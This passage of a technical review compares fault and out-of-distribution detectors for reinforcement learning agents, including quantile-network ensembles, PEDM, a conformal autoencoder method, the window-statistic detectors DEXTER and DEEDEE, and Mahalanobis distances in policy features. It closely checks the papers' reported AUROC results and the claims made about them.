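| Gaussian noise, weakest to strongest | 0.68, 0.74, 0.82 | 0.64, 0.73, 0.83 |
| Impulse noise, weakest to strongest | 0.69, 0.76, 0.81 | 0.65, 0.76, 0.83 |
| Motion blur, weakest to strongest | 0.70, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.90, 0.86, 0.83 |
| Pixelation, weaker and stronger | 0.59, 0.56 | 0.82, 0.63 |

The ensemble does much better than DropConnect on blur and pixelation. The two methods are about equal on noise, with DropConnect slightly ahead when the noise is weak.

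The claim about low variation also needs a caveat. On CartPole, the ensemble's standard deviations were 0.045 and 0.064 on its two faults, while dropout's were 0.013, 0.049 and 0.069 on its three. On pixelated Pong, all five ensemble trials gave exactly 0.823. Neither pixelation nor a trained ensemble involves randomness, so the Pong trials most likely reused the same trained networks. Dropout and DropConnect draw random numbers at test time, so their scores vary even when the networks are reused. If the Pong trials did reuse networks, the ensemble's identical scores are no evidence that retraining would give the same result.

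### Quantile networks that predict the next reading

Danesh and Fern took the other route and predicted observations. Their main detector is an ensemble of recurrent implicit quantile networks, or RIQNs. An implicit quantile network takes a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the value that the next reading should stay below with probability $\tau$. Let $u$ be the observed reading minus the predicted one. Apart from some smoothing near zero, the training penalty is

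$$\rho_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau\,u & \text{if } u\ge 0,\\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u<0.\end{cases}$$

For $\tau=0.9$, a prediction that is 1 too low adds 0.9 to the loss and one that is 1 too high adds 0.1, so the network learns to predict a value that 90% of readings fall below. Using random values of $\tau$ produces random samples from the predicted distribution. "Recurrent" means the network also has a memory that carries information forward from earlier steps.

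Each RIQN predicts one reading from the past readings, without the agent's action. With five models and eight samples from each, the score is the average distance between the 40 samples and the observation:

$$z_t=\frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\big\lVert o_t-\hat o_t^{(i)}\big\rVert_1 .$$

Unlike PEDM's minimum, this average stays above zero on normal steps wherever the environment is random.

The test covered Acrobot (a two-link pendulum), CartPole, LunarLander and four simulated walking or running robots. The four sensor faults were noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and slow drift. The four dynamics faults were wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity and altered body parts or engines. The researchers compared RIQN with a variant that feeds the mean of its samples back in when it predicts several steps ahead, a recurrent network that predicts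 a single value, and a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are averaged). Averaging their figures over the seven environments gives these AUROCs for one-step predictions:

| Model | Sensor faults | Dynamics faults |
|---|---|---|
| RIQN | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| RIQN with mean sampling | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Single-value recurrent network | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Danesh and Fern rank plain RIQN first overall. It does not lead in the sensor column because of one environment, Walker2D, where it scored 0.74 and the random forest 0.996. In the other six environments, RIQN scores at least 0.98 and the random forest scores far lower. The Walker2D figures fit the usual pattern almost perfectly if read from right to left, so they may have been entered in reverse. Without Walker2D, RIQN leads on sensor faults with 0.99 against 0.97 for the single-value network.

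All four models ran as ensembles, so RIQN's lead is not evidence on whether ensembles beat other methods. In a separate experiment, Danesh and Fern compared an ensemble of five RIQNs with a single RIQN. The ensemble had a higher AUROC in all seven environments, with an average of 0.87 against 0.82. Extra samples probably don't explain the gain, because they found no clear benefit from drawing more than eight samples per model when the number of models was fixed. But they also gave the ensemble members different training settings, so the gain may come partly from averaging over good and bad settings. Memory mattered at least as much as ensembling. Replacing it with a fixed window of past readings lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot and from 0.87 to 0.80 on Ant, a four-legged robot.

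(The averages in these experiments don't match the breakdown by fault type. In six environments, the midpoint of RIQN's sensor and dynamics scores is 3 to 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than the overall average, and on Walker2D it is about 5 points lower. Differences of a few points between models should therefore carry little weight.)

Predicting further ahead helped with only one fault, slow sensor drift. A model that predicts one step ahead starts from a reading that has already drifted, so its error reflects only the tiny drift added in that step. A prediction ten or twenty steps ahead starts from an older reading, so its error includes all the drift since then. For sudden faults, longer predictions mostly made detection worse.

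Danesh and Fern also ran a CUSUM on the scores to raise alarms. RIQN's alarms came on average 3 to 7 steps after onset, with false alarms on 7% to 17% of normal steps. Alarms raised at random on 10% of steps would come about ten steps after onset, so these delays are only moderately better than chance. They tested one trained policy per environment.

### PEDM against eight baselines

Haider and colleagues gave their models the action as well. Their 2023 test of PEDM used four robotics tasks: CartPole, HalfCheetah, Pusher and Reacher, in which an arm reaches for a target. They changed body masses, scaled or offset the agent's actions, added noise to the actions, or pushed one part of the body with a constant force. For each task they trained one agent, recorded 50 normal episodes and ran 100 test episodes per fault, with a random onset. They left out UBOOD because it needs an agent that picks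 from a finite list of actions, and compared PEDM with eight other detectors. For severe faults, which altered the original values by up to 100%, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | What the score measures | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | likelihood under one bell curve | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian mixture | likelihood under several bell curves | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
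| Isolation forest | how easily random splits separate a point from the rest | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| KNN | distance to the nearest normal states | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| KNN+ | the same, for whole transitions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| LSTM | error of one recurrent network | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| LSTM+ | the same, with actions as input | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| RIQN | average error of quantile networks | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
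| PEDM | smallest error of a dynamics-model ensemble | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

PEDM ranks first in every environment, tied with KNN+ on HalfCheetah. Its largest lead is on CartPole, where the agent handled the faults so well that its reward fell by only 2%. The states stayed similar to those seen in training, so only a detector that relates each action to its outcome could detect much.

Another part of the lead comes from how the test labels steps. Haider and colleagues ran the same detectors on minor faults, which changed the original values by 1% and left the agent's reward within 1% of normal. A detector should score about 0.5 there, but KNN+ scored 0.29 on CartPole and the plain Gaussian scored 0.23 on Pusher. They attribute this to a short phase at the start of these tasks in which the robot moves into position. Such states are rare in the training data, so density-based detectors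 give them high novelty scores, but the test labels them normal because they come before the fault begins. This is the same time effect that the matched-time comparison removes, except that here it makes the detectors look worse.

The minor faults can serve as a rough null baseline for the severe ones. Subtracting each detector's excess over 0.5 on the minor faults gives:

| | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher | Average |
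|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM, as reported | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| KNN+, as reported | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| PEDM, adjusted | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| KNN+, adjusted | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The adjustment is crude, since a run with a 1% fault is not quite clean and an AUROC near 1 has little room to rise. But it cuts PEDM's average lead over KNN+, a simple nearest-neighbour method, from 0.12 to about 0.03, and puts KNN+ ahead on two of the four tasks.

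Haider and colleagues also tested PEDM on Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, but could not reproduce the RIQN results and copied the published scores instead. PEDM scored higher in three environments and lower in four, and they called the two methods comparable. But the RIQN scores they copied range from 0.91 to 0.95, while the version of Danesh and Fern's paper that reports results for each model gives RIQN 0.98 or higher in six of the seven environments. Compared with those scores, PEDM would be lower in five environments, tied on Acrobot and higher only on Walker2D, where RIQN's score is suspect.

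The faults also differed in strength between the two papers. Sensor drift lowered HalfCheetah's reward by 29% in Danesh and Fern's runs and by less than 1% in those of Haider and colleagues. Noise had a larger effect in Haider and colleagues' runs, where it lowered LunarLander's reward from 222 to −129, compared with 214 to 186 in Danesh and Fern's. PEDM detected the noise almost perfectly and did worst on drift, with AUROCs as low as 0.57 on CartPole, but because the faults differed in strength, neither result can be fairly compared with RIQN's.

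### A conformal guarantee

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, replaced the dynamics models with five conditional variational autoencoders. In each one, an encoder compresses the next state into a short code given the current state, and a decoder reconstructs the next state from that code and the current state. The score is the squared reconstruction error, which training makes small for transitions that occur often. Unlike PEDM's networks, the autoencoders receive the next state as an input and never receive the action, because the policy is supposed to determine the action from the current state.

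They set the threshold with conformal prediction. The usual method sorts $n$ scores from normal data from smallest to largest and uses the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated false-alarm rate. With 99 scores and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new normal score has a 5% chance of exceeding it if the new score is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely.

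This argument uses no anomalous data, so it limits false alarms but does not guarantee that faults are detected. The corresponding theorem in *iDECODe* (2022), a detector for classifiers, bounds the probability of a false detection. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), which presents a monitor for robot policies, states that its calibration does not guarantee the detection of failures, and that no method could do so without failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions.

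Prashant and colleagues nevertheless claim a guaranteed true-positive rate of $1-\delta$. They set the threshold at the $\delta$-quantile of the normal errors and raise an alarm when all five networks' errors reach it. The claim can hold for a single network if errors on anomalous transitions tend to be at least as large as on normal ones. With $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is the 5th percentile of normal errors, and at least 95% of anomalous transitions then exceed it. But 95% of normal transitions exceed it too, and an alarm raised at random on 95% of all steps would satisfy the same guarantee.

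Requiring all five networks to agree reduces false alarms, the paper's stated reason for using an ensemble, but it weakens the guarantee. If each network misses up to 5% of anomalous transitions and the misses never overlap, the ensemble misses up to 25%. The calibration errors may also not be exchangeable, because they come from consecutive steps of a running environment, and neighbouring steps resemble each other. The robot-policy monitor avoids this problem by calibrating on whole runs, and so does *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which also limits its guarantee to in-distribution data.

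The experiments measured AUROC, which covers all thresholds at once and therefore doesn't test the guarantee. They covered LunarLander, Ant, Pendulum and CartPole, with 1,000 normal episodes and 1,000 faulty ones for each. Half of the faulty episodes had physical parameters drawn at random from a wide range, and half had random changes to the agent's actions. The rivals were PEDM, the time-series detector DEXTER, DropConnect and UBOOD. Averaged over the four environments, the three detectors with results on both kinds of fault scored as follows:

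| Detector | Changed physics | Perturbed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder ensemble | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| PEDM | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DEXTER | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The new detector is the most consistent of the three, but DEXTER beat it on perturbed actions in every environment except LunarLander. Prashant and colleagues report gains of at least 17% on LunarLander, 4% on Pendulum and 8% on CartPole, but these are relative gains over PEDM. DEXTER was the stronger rival on LunarLander and CartPole, where the gains over it are 16% and 6%.

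PEDM's scores are far below the 0.85 to 0.96 that Haider and colleagues measured, and the test may account for much of the difference. The ranges for the altered physics include the training values, so some "faulty" episodes are nearly normal. Each episode also ends at the first alarm, so a single high score among hundreds can cause a false detection in a normal episode. The paper gives one figure per environment and detector, and doesn't show how much the results vary across independently trained copies of the agent.

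### Can the wins be added together?

By 2025, then, ensembles had a good record, but the detectors behind it had little in common beyond the use of several networks or several heads:

| Comparison | What the members estimate | When the score is high |
|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and colleagues | the value of each action | the members disagree |
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | the agent's own outputs, such as action values | the members disagree |
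| Danesh and Fern | the next reading, from past readings | the predictions are wrong on average |
| Haider and colleagues | the next state, from state and action | even the closest prediction is wrong |
| Prashant and colleagues | the next state, rebuilt given the current one | the rebuilding errors are large |

None of these papers tests an ensemble of value estimates against an ensemble of dynamics models. Prashant and colleagues came closest by running both UBOOD and PEDM on changed physics. PEDM scored higher in three of the four environments, including Ant, where it scored 0.85 and UBOOD scored 0.38. But they ran UBOOD with dropout, which Sedlmeier and colleagues had found unreliable, instead of the bootstrap heads that had worked.

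Haider and colleagues provided the clearest evidence that the wins have different causes when they replaced PEDM's smallest error with the variance of the same networks' predictions. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.48 on Reacher and from 0.93 to 0.70 on HalfCheetah, and detection also worsened on CartPole and Pusher. PEDM's advantage on these faults therefore depended on comparing the predictions with the state that followed.

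## Can simple statistics over a window match a learned dynamics model?

PEDM scores each transition independently, and Nasvytis and colleagues argue that it can therefore miss faults whose effects are correlated in time. Earlier benchmarks mostly added independent noise at every step or made one lasting change, such as stronger gravity. Dust on a robot's camera lens fits neither category, because it distorts every image in much the same way for as long as it stays there. Their detector, DEXTER, computes statistics over a short window of recent readings and has no model of the dynamics.

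### Why single steps can look ordinary

Suppose the state never changes, so the agent's only reading is noise. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the fault change how the noise arises:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{before onset:}\quad y_t&=\varepsilon_t\\ \text{after onset:}\quad y_t&=0.95\,y_{t-1}+0.31\,\varepsilon_t\end{aligned}$$

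The factor 0.31 keeps the standard deviation of $y_t$ at 1. A dynamics model trained on the normal readings learns that the last reading doesn't help predict the next, so it always predicts the same bell curve around 0. After the fault begins, each individual reading still follows that bell curve, so PEDM's score has the same distribution before and after the fault, and its AUROC is 0.5 however good its networks are.

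Ten readings in a row tell the two kinds of noise apart easily:

| Standard deviation of | Before onset | After onset |
|---|---|---|
| one reading | 1 | 1 |
| the change from one reading to the next | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| the mean of ten readings | 0.32 | 0.92 |

Correlated noise stays on one side of zero for a while, so it averages out less over a window than independent noise does. An alarm based only on the window mean's distance from zero would have an AUROC of 0.79 on windows entirely after onset.

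When the reading also contains real motion, as on CartPole, the model must predict the next noisy reading from the current noisy one, so its error contains the noise of both. If the noise persists from one reading to the next, the two noise terms largely cancel, and the prediction error can fall below normal. An alarm that triggers only on high errors will also miss this.

### How DEXTER scores a window

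At each time step, DEXTER treats each reading's values over the last ten states as a separate short time series. The tsfresh software library computes features of each series, from the median and the number of peaks to autocorrelations and Fourier statistics. In a follow-up paper, *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) count 794 features per reading. Nasvytis and colleagues wanted a broad set of features so that they would not have to guess the type of fault in advance.

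DEXTER fits a separate isolation forest for each reading, using windows from normal runs. An isolation forest is a set of decision trees, each of which repeatedly picks a random feature and a random split between the smallest and largest value of that feature in its data, until every data point is separated from the others. Unusual points take fewer splits to separate, so a lower average number of splits across the trees gives a higher anomaly score. DEXTER scores a time step by averaging the scores of all the readings.

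The detector never receives the action, so it can't identify an action that had the wrong effect unless the series of states is also unusual. Averaging over readings dilutes a fault that affects only one sensor. The score also stops growing with severity, because every split lies within the range of the normal data. If the largest normal value of a feature was 11, values of 12 and 1,000 follow the same path through the trees.

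The sequential version, DEXTER+C, runs a CUSUM without slack on the differences between the scores and their average on held-out normal data. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold, which Nasvytis and colleagues set so that 1% of clean episodes should exceed it. They also built PEDM+C, which does the same with PEDM's scores.

The published pseudocode may miss the 1% false-alarm target, because it resets the sum at zero during testing but not when it computes the threshold. In a clean episode whose scores are 1 below average for 100 steps and then 1 above average for 100 steps, the sum without the reset falls to −100 and climbs back to 0, so its maximum is 0. With the reset, it stays at 0 and then climbs to 100. A threshold computed from such episodes would trigger an alarm in every clean run like this one. If the scores have no trend, the mismatch only roughly doubles the false-alarm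 rate. Nasvytis and colleagues don't report how often either detector raised an alarm on clean episodes.

### Results on correlated noise

For the main test, the researchers trained a separate agent at each noise level, so that independent noise was part of its normal experience. At a random step they made the noise correlated without changing its strength. In the "1-step" version each noise value depends on the previous one, and in the "2-step" version it depends on the value two steps back. They ran three kinds of test: a series of pure noise like the example above, noise added to the agent's observations, and noise added to the true state before the simulator computes the next one. The last kind changes the dynamics.

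They also ran two changepoint detectors from statistics, which look for the moment when a data stream changes. OCD, by Chen, Wang and Samworth, tests each reading for shifts of several sizes in its mean and combines the results. The other, by Hock Peng Chan, tests whether some of the readings have started to follow a mixture of distributions. The AUROCs below are averages over the noise levels, and over both kinds of correlation unless the row names one:

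| Test | OCD | Chan | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Noisy observations, CartPole | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Noisy observations, Acrobot | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Noisy observations, Reacher, 1-step | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Noisy observations, Reacher, 2-step | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Noisy state, CartPole | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
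| Noisy state, Reacher | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

DEXTER came first in 30 of the 32 settings, and its alarms came sooner in most of them. With noisy observations on CartPole and Acrobot, DEXTER+C took 8 to 43 steps to raise an alarm and PEDM+C took 79 to 199, in episodes of about 200 steps. DEXTER did poorly on Reacher, where its AUROC for 2-step noise was barely above 0.6 and its alarms took between 72 and 197 steps.

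The pure-noise test gives the clearest evidence for the argument because its normal readings have no trend, so a score can't gain from the anomalous steps coming later in the episode. PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50 there, as the example predicts. These scores also support the claim that the noise kept its strength, although the paper's formulas have no rescaling factor like the 0.31 above. Without one, a correlation of 0.95 would make the noise spread 3.2 times as wide. The size of single readings would then give an AUROC of about 0.81, and PEDM should have detected the difference.

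Reacher with 1-step noise is an exception to the argument. PEDM nearly tied with DEXTER there, and PEDM+C raised its alarm after about 20 steps. PEDM+C adds up only high scores, so PEDM's errors must have risen.

The changepoint detectors were a weak test of simple statistics. OCD tests for a change in the mean, and the mean of the noise stays at zero. The settings also put both detectors at a disadvantage. Each takes a parameter called patience, the expected time until a false alarm on normal data, and the researchers set it to the average episode length. If the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, about 63% of clean episodes would trigger one, compared with the 1% target for DEXTER+C. On Reacher, the researchers report, both detectors almost always raised an alarm within the first few steps. If the alarm then stays on, it marks normal and anomalous steps alike, which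 gives an AUROC near 0.5.

According to an appendix to the paper, the reported figure is the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. A detector whose score falls when the fault begins therefore gets the same credit as one whose score rises. The reported figure can't be below 0.5, so a detector that guesses will on average appear slightly better than chance. An operator would have to know beforehand whether a rising or falling score signals a fault.

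### The older faults, minor and severe

Nasvytis and colleagues then ran both detectors on the faults that Haider and colleagues had designed for PEDM, in the same minor (1%) and severe (up to 100%) versions. The averages over the five faults are:

| | PEDM, minor | PEDM, severe | DEXTER, minor | DEXTER, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CartPole | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| AUROC, Reacher | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
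| Steps to alarm, CartPole | 142 | 2 | 45 | 85 |
| Steps to alarm, Reacher | 200 | 169 | 50 | 71 |

They conclude that DEXTER is generally better on minor faults and PEDM on severe ones, and suggest combining the two. PEDM's lead on severe faults is in line with Haider and colleagues' own test.

DEXTER's lead on minor faults is doubtful. A detector should score near 0.5 on changes of 1%, but DEXTER scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on all ten minor faults, and in nine of the ten cases it scored lower when the fault was stronger. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that DEXTER needs a window of data before it can respond, which could explain a low score on severe faults but not a high score on minor ones. The more likely cause is the time effect that pushed two of Haider and colleagues' density-based detectors down to 0.23 and 0.29 on minor faults. The two-sided AUROC hides the direction of that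 effect and would turn those scores into 0.77 and 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues don't report a run with no fault, which would have settled the question.

On Reacher, PEDM's AUROC was 0.95 to 0.98 for severe changes to action strength, action offset and pushing force, but PEDM+C took 192 to 201 steps to raise an alarm, which amounts to missing the fault in most episodes. Either large errors in some clean episodes pushed the threshold too high, or the scores fell during the fault and the two-sided AUROC did not show the drop.

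The independent test by Prashant and colleagues only partly agrees with DEXTER's own paper. In that test, DEXTER did worse than PEDM on changed physics but better on perturbed actions, whereas in DEXTER's paper PEDM did better on severe action faults.

### DEEDEE: two features instead of 794

DEEDEE keeps the ten-step window, the isolation forest for each reading and the final average, and replaces the 794 features with two. One is the mean of the window. The other is a similarity between the latest value $x_w$ and the earlier values in the window:

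$$k=s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\right),\qquad d=\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2 .$$

The similarity is high when the latest value is close to the others. Aljaafari and colleagues set $s=1.5$ and tuned $\sigma$ on 100 separate episodes. They count both as extra settings that DEXTER doesn't need, but $s$ should make no difference. An isolation forest splits a feature between its smallest and largest values, so multiplying every value by 1.5 leaves the trees equivalent.

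The paper does not explain why the detector catches correlated noise without an autocorrelation feature. The toy example suggests that the similarity and the spread of the window mean already reflect autocorrelation. If the noise has variance 1 and the correlation between readings $j$ steps apart is $\rho_j$, the expected value of $d$ is $2\sum_{j=1}^{9}(1-\rho_j)$, which is 18 for independent noise and about 4 for the correlated noise in the example. The spread of the window mean nearly triples under the correlated noise.

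DEEDEE and DEXTER are not independent. Christian Schroeder de Witt is an author of both papers, and the DEEDEE team used the earlier group's code for DEXTER, PEDM and the changepoint detectors. On correlated noise, the published scores of those four detectors match the earlier ones to the second decimal, so the researchers may have copied them instead of running the detectors again. DEEDEE beat both changepoint detectors in all 24 settings. The table gives the AUROCs of the other three, with 1-step correlation first in each cell and 2-step correlation second:

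| Noise | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations, CartPole, light | 0.55, 0.62 | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.84 |
| Observations, CartPole, medium | 0.60, 0.51 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.89 |
| Observations, CartPole, strong | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.87 |
| Observations, Reacher, light | 0.81, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.60 | 0.83, 0.78 |
| Observations, Reacher, medium | 0.84, 0.51 | 0.91, 0.63 | 0.87, 0.80 |
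| Observations, Reacher, strong | 0.87, 0.50 | 0.97, 0.61 | 0.82, 0.77 |
| State, CartPole, light | 0.66, 0.64 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| State, CartPole, medium | 0.63, 0.61 | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.87, 0.78 |
| State, CartPole, strong | 0.59, 0.56 | 0.84, 0.77 | 0.87, 0.79 |
| State, Reacher, light | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.56, 0.62 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| State, Reacher, medium | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.87, 0.87 |
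| State, Reacher, strong | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.67 | 0.77, 0.73 |

DEEDEE outperformed PEDM in 11 of the 12 tests with noisy observations, not all 12 as Aljaafari and colleagues write. PEDM leads by 0.87 to 0.82 on Reacher with strong 1-step noise. They also count seven wins over DEXTER in the same 12 tests, but one of these is a tie at 0.93. Nearly all of DEEDEE's advantage over DEXTER comes from Reacher, where it averages 13 points on a 100-point scale. On CartPole the difference is under 2 points.

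On the older faults, the first figure in each cell is for the minor fault and the second for the severe one:

| Fault | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, action strength | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.85, 0.76 |
| Pusher, action noise | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Pusher, action offset | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.85 |
| Pusher, body mass | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.85, 0.88 | 0.85, 0.83 |
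| Pusher, pushing force | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Reacher, action strength | 0.62, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.69 | 0.73, 0.65 |
| Reacher, action noise | 0.59, 0.99 | 0.72, 0.62 | 0.65, 0.65 |
| Reacher, action offset | 0.61, 0.98 | 0.74, 0.66 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| Reacher, body mass | 0.64, 0.56 | 0.85, 0.88 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| Reacher, pushing force | 0.74, 0.98 | 0.76, 0.69 | 0.65, 0.65 |

DEEDEE does worse than DEXTER in 12 of these 20 settings, ties in five and does better in three. It also does clearly worse than PEDM on four of the five severe Reacher faults. The DEXTER scores printed here for body mass on Reacher, 0.85 and 0.88, look like a copying error. They are identical to the Pusher scores for the same fault, and DEXTER's own paper gives 0.71 and 0.73.

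In seven of the ten rows, DEEDEE has the same score for the minor and the severe fault. A detector that responded to the fault would almost certainly score differently when the change is up to a hundred times as large. The scores therefore probably reflect, at least in part, the position of the labelled steps within the episode, so this half of the comparison is weak evidence of how well either window detector detects faults.

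### The claims of 5 points and 600 times

The abstract of the DEEDEE paper claims an average gain of about 5% in accuracy, but the figures are AUROCs, and the gain depends on which tests are included. DEEDEE scores 4.9 points higher than DEXTER with noisy observations and 9.4 higher with noisy states, but 2.8 lower on the older faults. Averaged over all 44 settings, the gain is 2.6 points, or 3.3 if DEXTER's own scores replace the two suspect ones.

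DEEDEE's claimed 600-fold reduction in compute is based on training times. Fitted to 45 Pusher episodes of 100 steps, DEEDEE took 2.17 seconds, PEDM 4 minutes, Chan's detector 6 minutes, OCD 15 minutes and DEXTER 20 minutes. DEEDEE was about 110 times faster than PEDM and 550 times faster than DEXTER, or 600 times if 2.17 is rounded down to 2. The paper doesn't report how much compute it takes to score a step, which matters more for a detector that has to run alongside an agent. It doesn't give a count of arithmetic operations either, though the abstract mentions one. Scoring should also take much less compute with two features instead of 794, but how much less is unknown.

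### Does simplicity explain the wins?

DEEDEE's results show that most of DEXTER's features were unnecessary for these tests. In an ablation over the 24 correlated-noise settings, the detector averages 0.76 with the window mean alone, 0.78 with the similarity alone and 0.82 with both, compared with 0.75 for DEXTER's full set. One plausible reason for DEXTER's lower score is that an isolation forest picks the feature for each split at random, so a few informative features among hundreds affect only a small share of the splits.

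This comparison varies only the features, since both detectors use the window and the isolation forests. Neither paper tests a much simpler detector that applies a plain distance measure to the window mean. The comparison with PEDM changes two things at once, because the window detectors have no learned model and have a memory of ten steps. The autocorrelation argument is about the memory. In the toy example, the model's prediction is always 0, so the average of ten signed prediction errors equals the window mean, and its spread also rises from 0.32 to 0.92. PEDM squares its errors, which removes the sign, and PEDM+C adds up the squared errors. A learned dynamics model with a window over its signed errors might therefore catch both correlated noise and severe physics faults, but neither group tested one. Mittag and colleagues' later comparison also tested DEXTER and DEXTER+C as complete detectors.

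Wider research on anomalies in time series supports some simple methods and not others. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (Yugay, Cui and colleagues, 2026) predicts each value from the preceding ones by ordinary linear regression and uses the squared error as the anomaly score. This method had the best average rank on all three of the paper's measures against 21 other detectors on six collections of single-variable series. It did worse than the deep network KAN-AD on anomalies in the shape of a series, scoring 0.48 against 0.77 on a measure that counts whole events. Because the regression is itself a prediction model, its overall success favours simple models over deep ones, not window statistics over prediction. Great flexibility can also be a handicap. *Normality Constraint Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that large pre-trained models often predict anomalies about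 as well as normal data, which shrinks the errors that should reveal a fault. Window statistics have a weaker record in *Anlu* (2026), another October preprint. There, a moving variance has an average rank of 8.90 over ten collections on one measure, against 2.60 for TimeRCD, a model pre-trained on synthetic anomalies.

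## Do distances in a network's learned features detect injected shifts?

An embedding distance measures how far an input lies from normal data in a network's internal features, whereas dynamics models and window statistics start from the readings that reach the agent. It is most appealing when observations are images, because a covariance matrix over thousands of pixels is hard to estimate and a trained agent already contains a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. Researchers report that such distances work on corrupted images. The evidence on changed physics comes from a related method, which predicts the features of the next observation and uses the prediction error as its score.

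### Distances in the policy's own features

The Mahalanobis detector on the policy network's last hidden layer first appeared in 2021 and was tested on Atari games. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, named the method MDX and extended the tests to classical control tasks and autonomous-driving scenarios. They tested it on three kinds of abnormal state. Random outliers are observations with Gaussian noise. Adversarial outliers are observations with a small change, computed from the network's weights, that pushes the policy towards a different action. Out-of-distribution (OOD) outliers are observations from another environment that replace some of the agent's own. The researchers conclude that MDX detects all three.

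Unlike most of the fault injections in the other comparisons, these tests contaminate individual observations and do not change the physics. Prashant and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can end up out-of-distribution. It can reach a state it rarely met in training, or it can act in an environment whose transition function has changed. MDX scores one state at a time, so it addresses only unfamiliar states.

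The adversarial test also favours policy features. The output layer computes the action from the last hidden layer, so an attack can change the action only by changing those features, which MDX measures. The attack could still go undetected if it moved the features into the middle of another action's normal group, because the score is the distance to the nearest group. A worn joint or a slipping wheel may not change the features.

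The 2024 version adds a threshold based on conformal inference, which, unlike the original chi-squared threshold, does not need the features to follow a Gaussian distribution. But no threshold can detect a fault if the features have lost the information about it.

### What the features can lose

Like the toy feature $\tanh(s)$, a policy network's features can discard the change that a detector needs, because training for reward keeps only what helps the agent choose an action. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across traffic, the colour of the cars does not affect the score. A network trained only on reward may map red and blue cars to the same features, and a distance in those features would then stay at its normal level if the cars changed colour.

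Training under normal conditions can't teach the network which unfamiliar changes matter. An alarm about the colour of the cars might be a nuisance, but the network can also miss changes that cause harm. If the floor always had the same friction, nothing in training pushed the network to encode signs of a slippery floor, which may make a robot fall.

In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) plotted the entropy of a policy, which is high when the policy spreads its choice over many actions, against a separate novelty score. The two were only weakly related at every stage of training, whether or not the detector flagged a novelty. They infer that the policy alone may be unable to reveal a novel transition. However, entropy is a single number computed from the output, so the hidden layer could still register changes that entropy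 doesn't reflect.

An earlier layer may keep more of the input, but it usually has more features and needs more normal data. The features can also come from a different network. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) describes a system that measures distance in a learned representation of physical observations instead of the policy's action groups. The system uses this distance to choose between the learned policy and a second controller.

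Compressing the features can also remove the signal. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which normal data vary most, but the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive in the directions in which they vary least. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another, unrelated to it, has 0.1. A fault that shifts the second feature by 1 adds 100 to the squared distance, but it adds nothing if the compression keeps only the first feature.

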